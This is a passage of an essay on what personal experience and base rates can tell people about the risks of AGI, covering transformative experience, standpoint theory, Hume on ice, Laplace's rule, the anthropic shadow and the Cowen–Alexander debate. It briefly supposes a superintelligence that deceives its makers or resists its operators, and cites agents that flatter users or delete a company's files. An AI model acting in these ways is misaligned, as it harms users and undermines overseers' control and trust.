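The remaining source of evidence is a person's own experience of similar things. Lewis used Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, as an example of something people have to taste to know what it tastes like. But someone who has been revolted by every intensely salty, savoury food she has tried can reasonably expect to dislike Vegemite.

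The Vegemite example shows that the first premise of the brother's argument is too strong. The woman who hates salty food has never tasted Vegemite, but her lived experience is still evidence about it. The brother could instead claim that experience is evidence about an unfamiliar thing only to the extent that the thing resembles what a person has already lived through. This weaker premise is much more plausible, but he would then have to argue that AGI will differ from present AI in ways that matter.

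His sister also has a problem. Two of the three kinds of evidence come from people who have already had the experience, but nobody has lived in a society that AGI has long reshaped, so there is nobody to ask or observe. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can at least talk to friends who have become vampires. For life after AGI, people have only evidence from similar experiences, and they disagree about which experiences are similar enough.

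In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul accepts that expert advice can tell people how much they would value an experience, but argues that this leaves out something they want to know. If someone tells a blind man that green will be his favourite colour once he can see, he still doesn't know what green looks like. Gaining sight also means giving things up, such as some of his skill at getting around without it, and it would help him to understand what he was giving them up for.

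Some critics think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that a woman who has looked after a much younger sibling has some idea of what being a parent is like. Paul answers that if the woman knows enough, having a child won't be transformative for her, because the transformation has already happened. This protects Paul's claim, but it also means nobody can assume an experience will be transformative for everyone. AGI might change the translator's life completely and make little difference to someone who already leaves most decisions to software.

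### Planning for what nobody has thought of

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, think Paul is right that transformative experiences are unusual but wrong that people can't plan for them rationally. People are ordinarily uncertain about which of several known possibilities will happen, but someone facing a transformative experience may not know what the possibilities are. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness she had never considered, in which she can still function reasonably well. Steele and Stefánsson call this awareness growth, and they think people can plan for it if they expect it.

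Their method is to add a "catch-all" to the list of possibilities, to stand for anything the person hasn't thought of. She can't describe what is in it, but she can ask how she would rate it if she knew. More exactly, she asks how someone would rate it who had her preferences and beliefs but was aware of more. If she isn't sure, she averages over the ratings she thinks that person might give:

$$v(f(E)) = \sum_{i} P(v_i^{+}) \cdot v_i^{+}(f(E))$$

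The left side is the value she now gives to choosing option $f$ if event $E$ happens, where $E$ can be the catch-all. Each $v_i^{+}$ is a way she might value things once she is more aware, and $P(v_i^{+})$ is how likely she thinks she is to come to value them that way. The formula holds in a simple case, where she is sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change, expects the probabilities of the events to stay the same, and does not mind which values she ends up with.

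Suppose a woman can move her family to a new town where an AGI runs the school, the clinic and the council. She values staying at 0. The outcomes of moving that she can think of, such as better teaching and less say over local decisions, average +4. But she thinks there is a 25% chance that the outcome will be one she hasn't thought of. She estimates that if she knew what it was, there would be a 30% chance she'd rate it +10 and a 70% chance she'd rate it −10, so its expected value is −4. Moving is then worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4), or +2, so she should move.

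If she thinks the bad surprise would be −40 instead of −10, the catch-all is worth −25 and moving is worth −3.25, so she should stay. Her decision depends on her estimate of how bad a surprise could be, and nobody has lived in such a town long enough to tell her whether that estimate is right.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she look at how surprises turned out in similar decisions. They mention a rule that the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose for environmental interventions, which is that surprises sometimes happen and are always bad. For a career change, surprises might be moderately good about as often as moderately bad. The method therefore needs a reference class, a set of past cases to compare the new one with. She will probably move to the town if she compares moving with changing jobs, but she may not if she compares it with releasing a foreign species into a lake.

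### What people can see from where they stand

A freelance translator and the owner of a translation agency can use the same AI for three years and learn different things. The owner sees that each job costs less, while the translator sees that clients now pay half her old rate for correcting a machine's draft. She also knows that some drafts take longer to correct than translating the original would have taken.

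Standpoint theory starts from differences like this. Nancy Hartsock developed a feminist version in the 1980s from Marx's idea that workers can understand capitalism in ways their employers tend not to. Patricia Hill Collins wrote about Black women who worked as servants in white households and saw how the families really lived, while the families had little reason to learn about their servants' lives. People with less power often have to understand those above them to get by, so they may notice things about power that the powerful miss.

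Standpoint theorists usually think that a person has to work for this knowledge. She achieves a standpoint by reflecting on her experience, usually with others in the same position, until she understands what causes it. The philosopher Alison Wylie stresses this, and also denies that the theory requires every member of a group to think alike. The translator whose rate has halved doesn't yet have a standpoint, because she might just blame a mean client. If she compares invoices with forty other translators and finds that the cuts began when their agencies all bought the same software, she has begun to achieve one.

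Bat-Ami Bar On objects that people are disadvantaged in more than one way, so it isn't clear whose view should count as better. A poor white man and a wealthy Black woman each have disadvantages the other lacks. Helen Longino argues that the theory is circular, because deciding which positions give the best view of society requires already knowing a good deal about society, and that knowledge also comes from somebody's position. A third objection is that disadvantage can keep people from knowing things, as when the agency owner has read the contract with the software company and the translator hasn't.

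These objections are strong against the claim that the least powerful people always know best. They are weaker against the more modest claim that people in certain positions are worth asking about certain subjects, and that others can then check what they say. Anyone can read the translators' invoices, but perhaps nobody would have thought to look if the translators hadn't complained.

Paul doubts that novels, films or imagination can ever fully show a person what it is like to fight in a war or receive a terminal diagnosis. So she recommends giving people who have had an experience more credence than our own imagination would suggest. Otherwise they may suffer epistemic injustice, which includes being believed less than they deserve because of who they are.

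### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, a theft he had nothing to do with. Facial recognition software had matched a poor image from the shop's security video with his old driving licence photo. The police then showed six photos, including his, to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked him out.

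Williams is Black, and a month earlier the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had reported that many facial recognition programs falsely matched Black and Asian faces more often than white ones. Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match and to review cases going back to 2017.

Anyone could have seen that the software was wrong by comparing the two pictures. He could say more from experience about how the police had treated the match, since they arrested him without first checking where he had been at the time of the theft. One case can't show a pattern, but lawyers and journalists compared his with other wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches, and most of the people in those cases were also Black. Standpoint theorists expect one person's experience to become knowledge about an institution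 in roughly this way.

Some people argue that testimony like his should carry more weight than warnings about AGI. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that people were already suffering. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that most definitions of AGI come from people with relatively more power over the technology, while those more likely to be harmed by it have little say.

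The argument is roughly that governments have limited time and attention, so they should attend to people like Williams first. One reason given is that what happened to Williams certainly happened and he can describe it, while nobody can testify to harm from a superintelligence. Another is that those who warn of such harm often work for AI companies, which might rather discuss a distant danger than a lawsuit.

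This is a good argument about whom governments should help first, but a much weaker one about how serious the danger from AGI is. Williams was owed an apology and better policing whatever AGI turns out to do. But to compare a present harm with a possible one, a government needs to estimate how likely the possible harm is and how bad it would be. The wrongful arrest was equally likely whether or not a superintelligence would obey people, so it is not evidence either way on that question.

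The arrest is better evidence about institutions. It shows that a police force can treat a possible match from software as an identification and that a company can sell software that works less well on some of the people it will be used on. Gebru and her co-authors similarly attribute present harms to the people and companies that deploy AI. If police forces and companies also deploy AGI, their record is evidence about how carefully they will deploy it. But the software that picked out Williams had no goals and couldn't have resisted when the police changed their rules, so the case is weak evidence about a system that might have goals and resist.

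Attention to one concern can sometimes serve the other. For example, a law that let independent experts inspect AI systems before the police bought them could also help with systems far more capable than facial recognition.

### Six questions about AGI

How much first-hand experience matters depends on the question about AGI. Some questions require it, because no description can fully replace it. For others it is only helpful, because people who have it notice things that others tend to miss. It is irrelevant to questions that a well-informed reader could answer just as well without it.

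| Question | First-hand experience |
|---|---|
| When will AGI come? | Beside the point |
| Will it follow instructions? | Helpful |
| Who will bear the harms? | Helpful |
| How will daily life feel? | Needed |
| Will it be conscious? | Beside the point, except perhaps for the AGI itself |
| Will people be glad of it? | Helpful |

The date AGI arrives depends on things like research, computer chips, money and how AGI is defined. Someone who had never used a chatbot could study all of these and make as good a forecast as the translator.

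People who use AI all day come across failures to follow instructions that nobody had thought to test for. But once Mollick reported the missing preregistration, researchers who had never used Fable could design a test for that kind of lapse and run it on later models.

Asking people outside the companies and governments in charge helps to show who will bear the harms. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a warning from climate science, where developed countries supply 89% of the government reviews of a UN climate panel summary for policymakers. They suggest that citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue, could give more people a say. They accept that specialists are indispensable and don't want a referendum on every technical detail.

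First-hand experience matters most for knowing how daily life with AGI will feel. Imagination may still help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Amy Kind's suggestion that a person with a good imagination could start from the experience of babysitting and gradually work up to imagining being a parent. The translator already knows how it feels to correct a machine's work instead of doing her own, so she could try to imagine a whole society in that position. But she would probably miss some details. Nomy Arpaly remarks that most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached its stomach. A society that AGI had long reshaped would be full of details that people had never considered.

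Only an AGI could tell first-hand whether it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. People who talk to it might still come away with a strong impression. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious, though few experts agreed. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, expects more people to react this way as AI improves, and thinks they shouldn't trust that reaction.

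McClelland imagines an AI that works on the same principles as current systems but has every feature that scientists would take as a strong sign of consciousness in an animal. For example, it monitors its own perceptions and balances competing goals. He argues that nobody could say whether it was conscious, because nobody can explain why a physical process should come with any experience at all.

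Global workspace theory illustrates the problem. It says that a person becomes conscious of something when her brain broadcasts information about it to many of its systems. This fits experiments in which people watching a basketball game fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. But all of the evidence comes from living organisms, so it can't show whether broadcasting information is enough or produces consciousness only in living things. That leaves open whether an AI that broadcasts information is conscious. McClelland calls this obstacle an "epistemic wall". People who think only living things can be conscious face the same obstacle, since finding consciousness in organisms doesn't show that it couldn't exist elsewhere.

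He concludes that people should take no view on whether such an AI is conscious, which goes further than being very unsure. He makes an exception for the language models of 2024, because he thinks it reasonable to deny that they are conscious. They learned to talk about feelings from text people wrote, so their claims to have feelings are poor evidence that they do.

McClelland's wall resembles the brother's first premise, because both limit evidence to the cases it came from. But McClelland applies evidence from humans to chimpanzees and not to AI, so he has to explain why the gap between a person and a machine is different in kind. Megan Peters, whose view he discusses, treats the gap as a matter of degree, with confidence falling as a creature gets less like a human. On her view, signs of consciousness in an AI could still be weak evidence. McClelland can reply that nobody knows how much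 weaker that evidence is, and it is hard to see how anyone would find out without a deep explanation of consciousness. Even an AGI's own report wouldn't settle whether it is conscious, because an unconscious system might say the same thing.

McClelland thinks people can act responsibly without knowing whether an AI is conscious. An AI could suffer only if it were sentient, meaning that some of its conscious states felt good or bad to it. Researchers might be able to work out that a certain system would have bad feelings if it were conscious, and he advises against building such a system. A system that would have no good or bad feelings even if it were conscious would be acceptable.

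It seems easier to learn whether people will be glad of AGI, since they could say so once they had lived with it. Until then, others can estimate how glad they will be from how people have felt about earlier changes. But Paul warns against relying too heavily on how people feel afterwards. People who have had a frontal lobotomy seem happy and content, she says, but this is no reason to have one. The operation changed the people who are now pleased with it. AGI might also change what people care about, so a survey in 2080 could find nearly everyone glad that their grandparents had built it. If the translator could read that survey today, she would know how those people felt about their lives, but she might still not want her grandchildren to become like them.

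## Whether the lack of experience is a reason to disbelieve

The brother thinks his sister's experience can't count for or against a warning about superintelligence, because nobody has lived with one. Other people treat the lack of experience as a reason to reject the warning, arguing that no machine will ever seize power or wipe out a species because none ever has. Philosophers debated this kind of reasoning long before computers existed, using ice as one of their main examples.

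### The king who had never seen ice

In 1690 John Locke told a story about a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam, now Thailand, that water in the Netherlands sometimes became hard enough in cold weather to hold an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, but this one convinced him that the man was lying. Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* gives an older example from Thomas More, who imagined a man in India who has only seen dark-skinned people and thinks it against nature for anyone to be white.

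The king's disbelief was reasonable, since all the water he had ever seen was liquid and travellers do make things up. But he was wrong, which counts against the view that uniform experience can prove something impossible.

The king of Siam's case was especially awkward for David Hume. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume argued that people should believe a report of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. He defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature and held that uniform experience amounts to a proof against one, but the king also had uniform experience against the report he disbelieved.

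Hume took up the problem in the 1750 edition, where the king became an Indian prince. He thought the prince "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first reports of frost, and that only very strong testimony should have persuaded him. But ice lay outside the prince's experience without contradicting it. Hume explained in a footnote that the people of Sumatra have only seen water in their own climate, where it always flows, so they can't be sure what it does in a Russian winter. He thought a dead man's return to life was different, because nobody in any age or country had observed it.

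George Campbell, a Scottish minister, replied in 1762 that the distinction made no difference. People learn the laws of nature only from experience, so the prince could object to ice just as Hume objected to resurrection, on the grounds that nobody, as far as he could discover, had ever observed it anywhere. If unfamiliar circumstances make ice credible despite the prince's experience, they can do the same for a resurrection, because no one alive in 1762 had seen what happens when a person sent by God orders a dead man to rise. According to *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998), Hume's early critics also objected that on his theory nobody could ever infer a new kind of fact.

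Hume might answer that the prince should have consulted other people's experience as well as his own. Earman replies by moving the example back in time. If our species began in the hot climate of Africa, there was a period when no human had seen ice, and pooling everyone's experience would have led them to the same mistake.

Earman also asks how the prince was supposed to know that temperature mattered. Every prediction goes from circumstances people have observed to circumstances they haven't, and they have to investigate to learn which differences matter. That seems right, so Hume can't draw a sharp line between what is contrary to experience and what lies outside it. But the distinction still works as a matter of degree. The prince has a lot of evidence about water on a hot day, a little about water on a cool night, and none about water in a Russian January.

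The translator has never dealt with a superintelligence, much as the prince had never seen frost, so her years of using well-behaved software don't rule out that one could deceive its makers. Her inexperience also gives her no reason to expect deception. The prince needed a trustworthy witness or a theory of freezing before he had grounds to believe in ice, and she needs something similar.

Richard Price, who prepared Thomas Bayes's work on probability for publication, thought Hume had underestimated how strongly testimony can support an improbable event. People rightly accept reports of very improbable events all the time. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the wrong numbers. Before the paper comes out, the odds against any given ticket are 999,999 to 1.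 But the paper is about 99 million times more likely to print a ticket's number if that ticket won than if it lost, because it would almost never print a particular losing number. With this likelihood ratio, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of the printed ticket, so the reader can be 99% sure it won.

The ambassador's report is weaker evidence than the newspaper's, because a liar who wants to amaze a king might easily make up a story about solid water, whereas a misprint is very unlikely to produce one particular number. Even so, the king should have asked how likely the ambassador was to invent the story, instead of considering only how strange it was.

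### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. If the chicken learned from experience, it would have been most confident of being fed on its last morning.

People can't avoid the chicken's position by refusing to learn from the past. *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction* (Millican, 2012) explains why Hume thought nobody can justify the assumption that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Logic can't prove it, because people can conceive of nature changing its course, and experience can't prove it either, because any argument from experience depends on it. Hume still relied on experience and thought everyone else would too, out of habit. He recommended modesty, especially about subjects far from everyday life.

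The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for how confident to be. Suppose something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials. If a person starts out treating every possible value of the underlying chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, and knows nothing else, then the probability that it will happen next time is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This is the rule of succession. After 100 days with food and none without, the probability that the chicken will be fed tomorrow is 101/102, or about 99%. More days with food would raise the probability, but never to 100%. Scientists also act as if something they have never observed could still happen. Earman points out that physicists still spend money on experiments to look for proton decay, though they have observed an immense number of protons and never confirmed that one decayed.

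The rule is much less reassuring over long periods. If something has happened in all of $n$ trials, the probability that it will happen in all of the next $r$ is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+r+1}$$

In three years the translator has worked with AI on about 750 days, none of them frightening. Under the rule, the probability that tomorrow will not be frightening either is 751/752, or 99.9%. The probability that none of the next 750 days will be frightening is only 751/1501, or about 50%. This probability falls towards zero as the period gets longer, so she could never use the rule to conclude that nothing frightening will ever happen. That limit comes from the rule's starting assumption. Earman notes that a person who begins by giving some probability to the chance of a good day being exactly 1 can become confident of that conclusion as the good days add up.

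All these calculations assume that each new day is the same kind of trial as the old ones. The chicken's last day wasn't, and the first day with a superintelligence wouldn't be either. With no earlier trials of the new kind, $s$ and $n$ are both zero, and the rule gives 1/2.

That figure contains no information about superintelligence, because it is just the average of all the values between 0 and 1 that the person started with. It also depends on how she phrases the question. If she asks separately whether the first superintelligence will be friendly, hostile or indifferent, she gets one half each time, so the three answers add up to 150%.

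To get anything better from Laplace's rule, she has to choose a reference class. In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander shows how much depends on the choice. Someone might say that there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and that none of them killed humanity. The rule would then give 101/102, or 99%, for surviving the next one. Someone else might say that an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and that the new species wiped out the old one every time, which would give 1/14, or 7%. Alexander doesn't endorse either figure. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis", he notes, and he thinks that choosing a class requires as much argument as any other way of approaching the question.

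### A record that only survivors can read

Human extinction brings a further complication, because nobody would be left to observe it. Humanity has come through every danger for 200,000 years, but anyone consulting the record would find that people had survived even if survival had been a fluke. The record therefore seems to be weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) quantifies this idea. The "shadow" is the set of histories that would have left no one to observe them. The paper's example can be pictured as 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given period and a 10% chance that people survive an eruption. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. Survivors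 who took one in eleven as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

In general, if $P$ is the chance of the disaster and $Q$ the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a disaster in their past is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

This is lower than $P$ whenever the disaster is sometimes fatal, and the gap widens as $Q$ gets smaller. If nobody could survive the disaster, no surviving planet would have one in its past, however common such disasters were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in history-based estimates of the probability of events that would certainly cause extinction. They criticise the physicists Hut and Rees for arguing that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays with far more energy have struck the Earth for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

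Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks people who argue for an anthropic shadow have answered the wrong question. They start from the chance of an eruption and work out what survivors will probably find, whereas survivors know what they have found and want to work out the chance. To do that, survivors have to use all their evidence, including the fact that they survived.

His point is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the people of a planet find one eruption in the last eleven periods and want to know whether the chance per period is one in two or one in eleven. As before, each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Among planets whose people survived, a record like theirs is about 3.9 times as probable if the chance is one in two, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But surviving all eleven periods is about 281 times as probable if the chance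 is one in eleven. Together, these favour one in eleven by about 72 to 1. A person who tossed a coin eleven times and got one head would reach the same ratio between the same two chances, even though nobody's survival depends on the coin. Counting survival as evidence therefore removes the bias, and the observed frequency is a fair guide to the chance of an eruption.

Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Jill can study the Earth's eruptions, but her existence doesn't depend on how severe they were. If she and Jack have the same geological record, Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different estimates. Jack's estimate should depend on the evidence he has, even though he could not have found a fatal eruption in his past.

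Survivorship can still mislead in other cases. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and is impressed that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had already lived to 100. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot.

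Other critics have reached similar conclusions. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds the same mistake in a parallel argument, which uses half of the evidence and ignores the rest. *Anthropically Blind* blames a crude estimation method, in which people pick whatever rate makes their observations most probable. The method's problems "have nothing to do with death", since someone who used it after tossing two tails would also conclude that heads was impossible. Thomas expects resistance to his premise that people should match their credence to a known chance even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist, because it conflicts with some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world.

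His argument looks sound for dangers that have been present all along. Using a model from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, he calculates that humanity's 200,000 years support a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of one in 14,000. But that model covers only natural risks. A volcanic eruption could have killed everyone at any time in those 200,000 years, whereas superintelligence has not existed yet. Humanity's survival up to now was equally probable whether a superintelligence would be lethal or harmless, so it is not evidence either way. This would be true even for an observer who could have outlived humanity. Ćirković and colleagues, who count AI among the man-made hazards, also think that deep history generally provides little information about such hazards.

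### Cowen and the printing press

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that most people have too little experience of radical change to know what to make of AI. He says that virtually everyone, or at least almost every American, has been living in a bubble "outside of history". Apart from the very old and those drafted to fight in Korea or Vietnam, they have known only relative safety under American dominance and no truly radical change in technology. He expects AI to bring such change and thinks most people are psychologically unable to imagine what comes next. The economist Noah Smith (2023) called the essay very good but rejected the premise about technology, which he thinks has been changing radically for over a decade.

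Cowen's main claim would hold even if Smith were right. Even people who lived through the arrival of the printing press had no idea that it would help bring about the scientific revolution or the religious wars of the seventeenth century. Cowen concludes that nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term effects of such technologies, and he recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction. He thinks society should "take the plunge" without ignoring the danger, and he has funded research on making AI do what people intend.

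Alexander accuses Cowen of what he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He considers three ways to fill in the missing steps. One is that Cowen might mean that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so the risk starts out low and only strong evidence should raise it. Alexander replies that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, the fact that no such ship has ever killed anyone wouldn't be a good reason to relax.

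Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures, perhaps a hundred, so its probability is about 1%. But anyone could lower that figure by thinking of more futures. The aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or on their way to Venus, but listing these possibilities doesn't make an attack less likely. Third, he might mean that people should treat a claim as false until someone proves it, which Alexander also rejects.

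Alexander estimates a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction. He thinks a person with no information about a claim should give it a 50% probability, and that anyone who gives another number has to argue for it. But 50%, which is what Laplace's rule gives with no trials, depends on how a person divides up the possibilities, just as the 1% did. So Alexander can't get a high probability from ignorance alone if Cowen can't get a low one.

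Cowen also has a better defence than any of the three Alexander offers him. He can say he was comparing two uncertain choices, not inferring safety from uncertainty. He thinks the stable world people grew up in is ending whatever anyone does about AI. Going without AI has its own dangers, and AI might help with some of them. In Alexander's story, people would presumably send the starship away if they could. But if they also knew that a plague was coming and that the aliens might have a cure, their ignorance about the aliens wouldn't settle what to do.

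Cowen can add that persuasive arguments for doom are easy to make. Destruction is simple to describe, while it is hard to explain how a complicated future would hold together, so he expects people to become gloomier the longer they discuss it. If clever people would produce a convincing story about extinction whether or not the danger was real, then hearing such a story has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This is a serious objection to fears that rest on a long chain of reasoning. It has much less force against evidence from a test that a particular system failed, because a safe system would be less likely to fail.

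A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points to the same weakness. An engineer in the 1950s could see from a reactor's design that it might melt down, even though nobody could have predicted everything nuclear power would do to society. Cowen accepts that people can predict a technology's short-term effects, though imperfectly. Whether a new system will obey its operators in its first month might be predictable in the same way.

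His defence also relies on his predictions that America will keep its lead if it presses on, that international cooperation won't work, and that the benefits will considerably outweigh the harm. These are claims about the medium term, which he says nobody can predict well. If he is right about that, agnosticism doesn't favour going ahead over holding back. He could point out that fire and printing turned out well on the whole, but then he would need to explain why AI belongs in the same reference class.

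### When absence counts as evidence

Thomas tells another story, in which Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing about small fish from this, because they would have slipped through the net. With a fine mesh, the same catch would be strong evidence that the pond had few small fish. Not having encountered something is evidence against it only to the extent that people would have come across it if it existed.

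Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans. Nobody had yet done a study, so there would have been no evidence even if it could. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a security guard at a shop that almost never gets robbed. The guard decides that every noise he hears is the wind. He is nearly always right, but he would decide the same thing during a robbery, so his colleagues learn nothing from his verdict.

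The claim "No superintelligence has ever harmed anyone" is like Sarah's report about small fish. If no superintelligence has existed, the claim is true however deadly one would be, so its likelihood ratio is 1. "No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far" is some evidence of safety, because AI systems do exist and some of the ways they might have been dangerous would have shown up by now.

Repeated safe outcomes can mislead people when each trial goes further than the last. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The patient takes it and is fine. Anyone who warns about a danger with an unknown threshold will probably be wrong several times before being right, and by then people may have stopped listening.

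Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose. Otherwise it has a lethal threshold, which is equally likely to be 100 mg, 200 mg or any other multiple of 100 up to 1,000. The patient starts at 100 mg, which has a 5% risk of killing him. He raises the dose by 100 mg at a time and survives 900 mg. The probability that the drug is harmless has now risen from 50% to 91%. But if it isn't harmless, the threshold must be 1,000 mg, so the risk of death from the next dose is 9%, almost twice the risk from the first. A series of ever more capable AI systems could follow the same pattern, in which each safe release makes it more likely that AI is safe in general but also increases the risk from the next release.

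How much the translator's quiet years should reassure her depends on what she would have expected to see. Suppose her credence that AGI would be dangerous was 30% when she started. She thinks she had a 20% chance of noticing something frightening at her desk within three years if AGI would be dangerous, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it wouldn't be. The likelihood ratio of seeing nothing is then 80/95, or 0.84, and her credence falls to about 27%. If she instead thinks she had a 90% chance of noticing something if AGI would be dangerous, the ratio is 10/95 and her credence falls to about 4%. If her brother is right that the ratio is 1, her credence stays at 30%, however many quiet years she has.

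## How judgement goes wrong when experience is missing

The translator and her brother both have to guess how likely she was to notice a danger at her desk. Neither has lived with a superintelligence, so they may base the guess on a film they saw, on what they know about people, or on a coherent story. Any of these can make AGI seem more or less dangerous than the evidence warrants.

### Films about robots

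Suppose the brother mentions superintelligence at dinner and a cousin says, "Like in *The Terminator*?" Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, got replies like this so often that in 2007 he wrote *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* about them. The cousin doesn't think the film is true, so her mistake isn't obvious.

Yudkowsky begins with the needs of storytellers, quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom says this may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

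A viewer could try to correct for this by imagining that the heroes lose. Yudkowsky thinks that isn't enough, because stories don't use probabilities. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, and admit she doesn't know about the rest, but a novelist has to commit to specific details, such as what the hero is holding when he walks through the door.

Every such decision makes the story less likely as a forecast. A plot that settles 20 independent matters, each with two equally likely outcomes, is one of $2^{20}$ possible plots, or about a million. Singling it out as a serious possibility takes a lot of evidence. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. In his view, someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to a 100-bit claim without the 98 bits needed to single it out for consideration.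 He thinks most of the work of forecasting is finding the few possibilities that deserve attention, and people who start from a film skip this step.

People also tend to take their questions from films they have seen. After watching *The Terminator*, they want to know who would win a war between humans and machines. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how its makers set it up.

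Yudkowsky thinks people treat the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films as if it had really happened on some other planet. He doesn't accuse them of confusing films with reality, since nobody who had seen the films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when the war was due. He once did something similar himself when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to suggest that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

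Fiction is poor evidence about AGI. A studio would probably have made *The Terminator* whether or not real AI was going to be dangerous, because audiences enjoy killer robots, so the film's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Stories about loyal robots are equally poor evidence that AGI will be safe. People who dismiss a warning because it sounds like science fiction are also treating fiction as evidence. Writers invent plagues and wars too, and that doesn't make real ones less likely.

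Stories can still help by prompting people to use knowledge they already have. The translator might read a novel in which nobody dares to switch off a dangerous computer because the hospitals depend on it. The novel isn't evidence that this would happen, but it may remind her of an agency that kept a terrible invoicing program for six years because replacing it would have delayed everyone's pay. Her memory is real but weak evidence about how hard it is for an organisation to give up software it relies on. However, a novel mostly brings back memories that fit its plot, so she should also try to recall programs the agency dropped within a week.

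### What comes easily to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This works well when the examples a person remembers are a fair sample. Someone who can quickly recall ten late trains on her line is probably right that the line is bad. But the heuristic works badly when something is memorable for another reason, such as having been in a film. Yudkowsky writes of *The Terminator*, "The movie is not believed, but it is available."

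Memory can be a poor sample even of a person's own experience. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied 73 experienced users of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on someone's behalf. When the researchers first asked each user to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet expectations, only 36 described a specific failure of the sort being studied, and the answers covered only 14 of the 23 kinds on the researchers' list.

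Each user then read short scenarios about five kinds of failure and said whether these had ever happened to them. Each of the 23 kinds had happened to at least one user. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it at the start. Across all 23 kinds, there was practically no correlation between how often people recalled a failure unprompted and how often they said they had experienced it. Some users may have stretched a vague memory to fit the scenario, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

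The translator easily remembers the jokes that AI ruined, because they were funny, and these memories may make AI in general seem harmless to her. If her brother has just read about an agent that deleted a company's files, AI may seem more dangerous to him for the same bad reason. Neither can remember an example of a danger that nobody has yet met or imagined.

### Human motives and mere tools

Someone might expect a superintelligence to want revenge on the people who had ordered it about. People usually work out what others want by imagining themselves in their place, which works because people are built alike. A person shut in a server room for years would resent it, but that is little evidence that a machine would, if nobody designed it to dislike confinement.

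Yudkowsky describes how people also generalise from fiction as if they had experienced it. Just as someone who has seen three zebras expects the fourth to behave like them, someone who has seen three Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, may expect anyone with a computer connected to their brain to become cold too.

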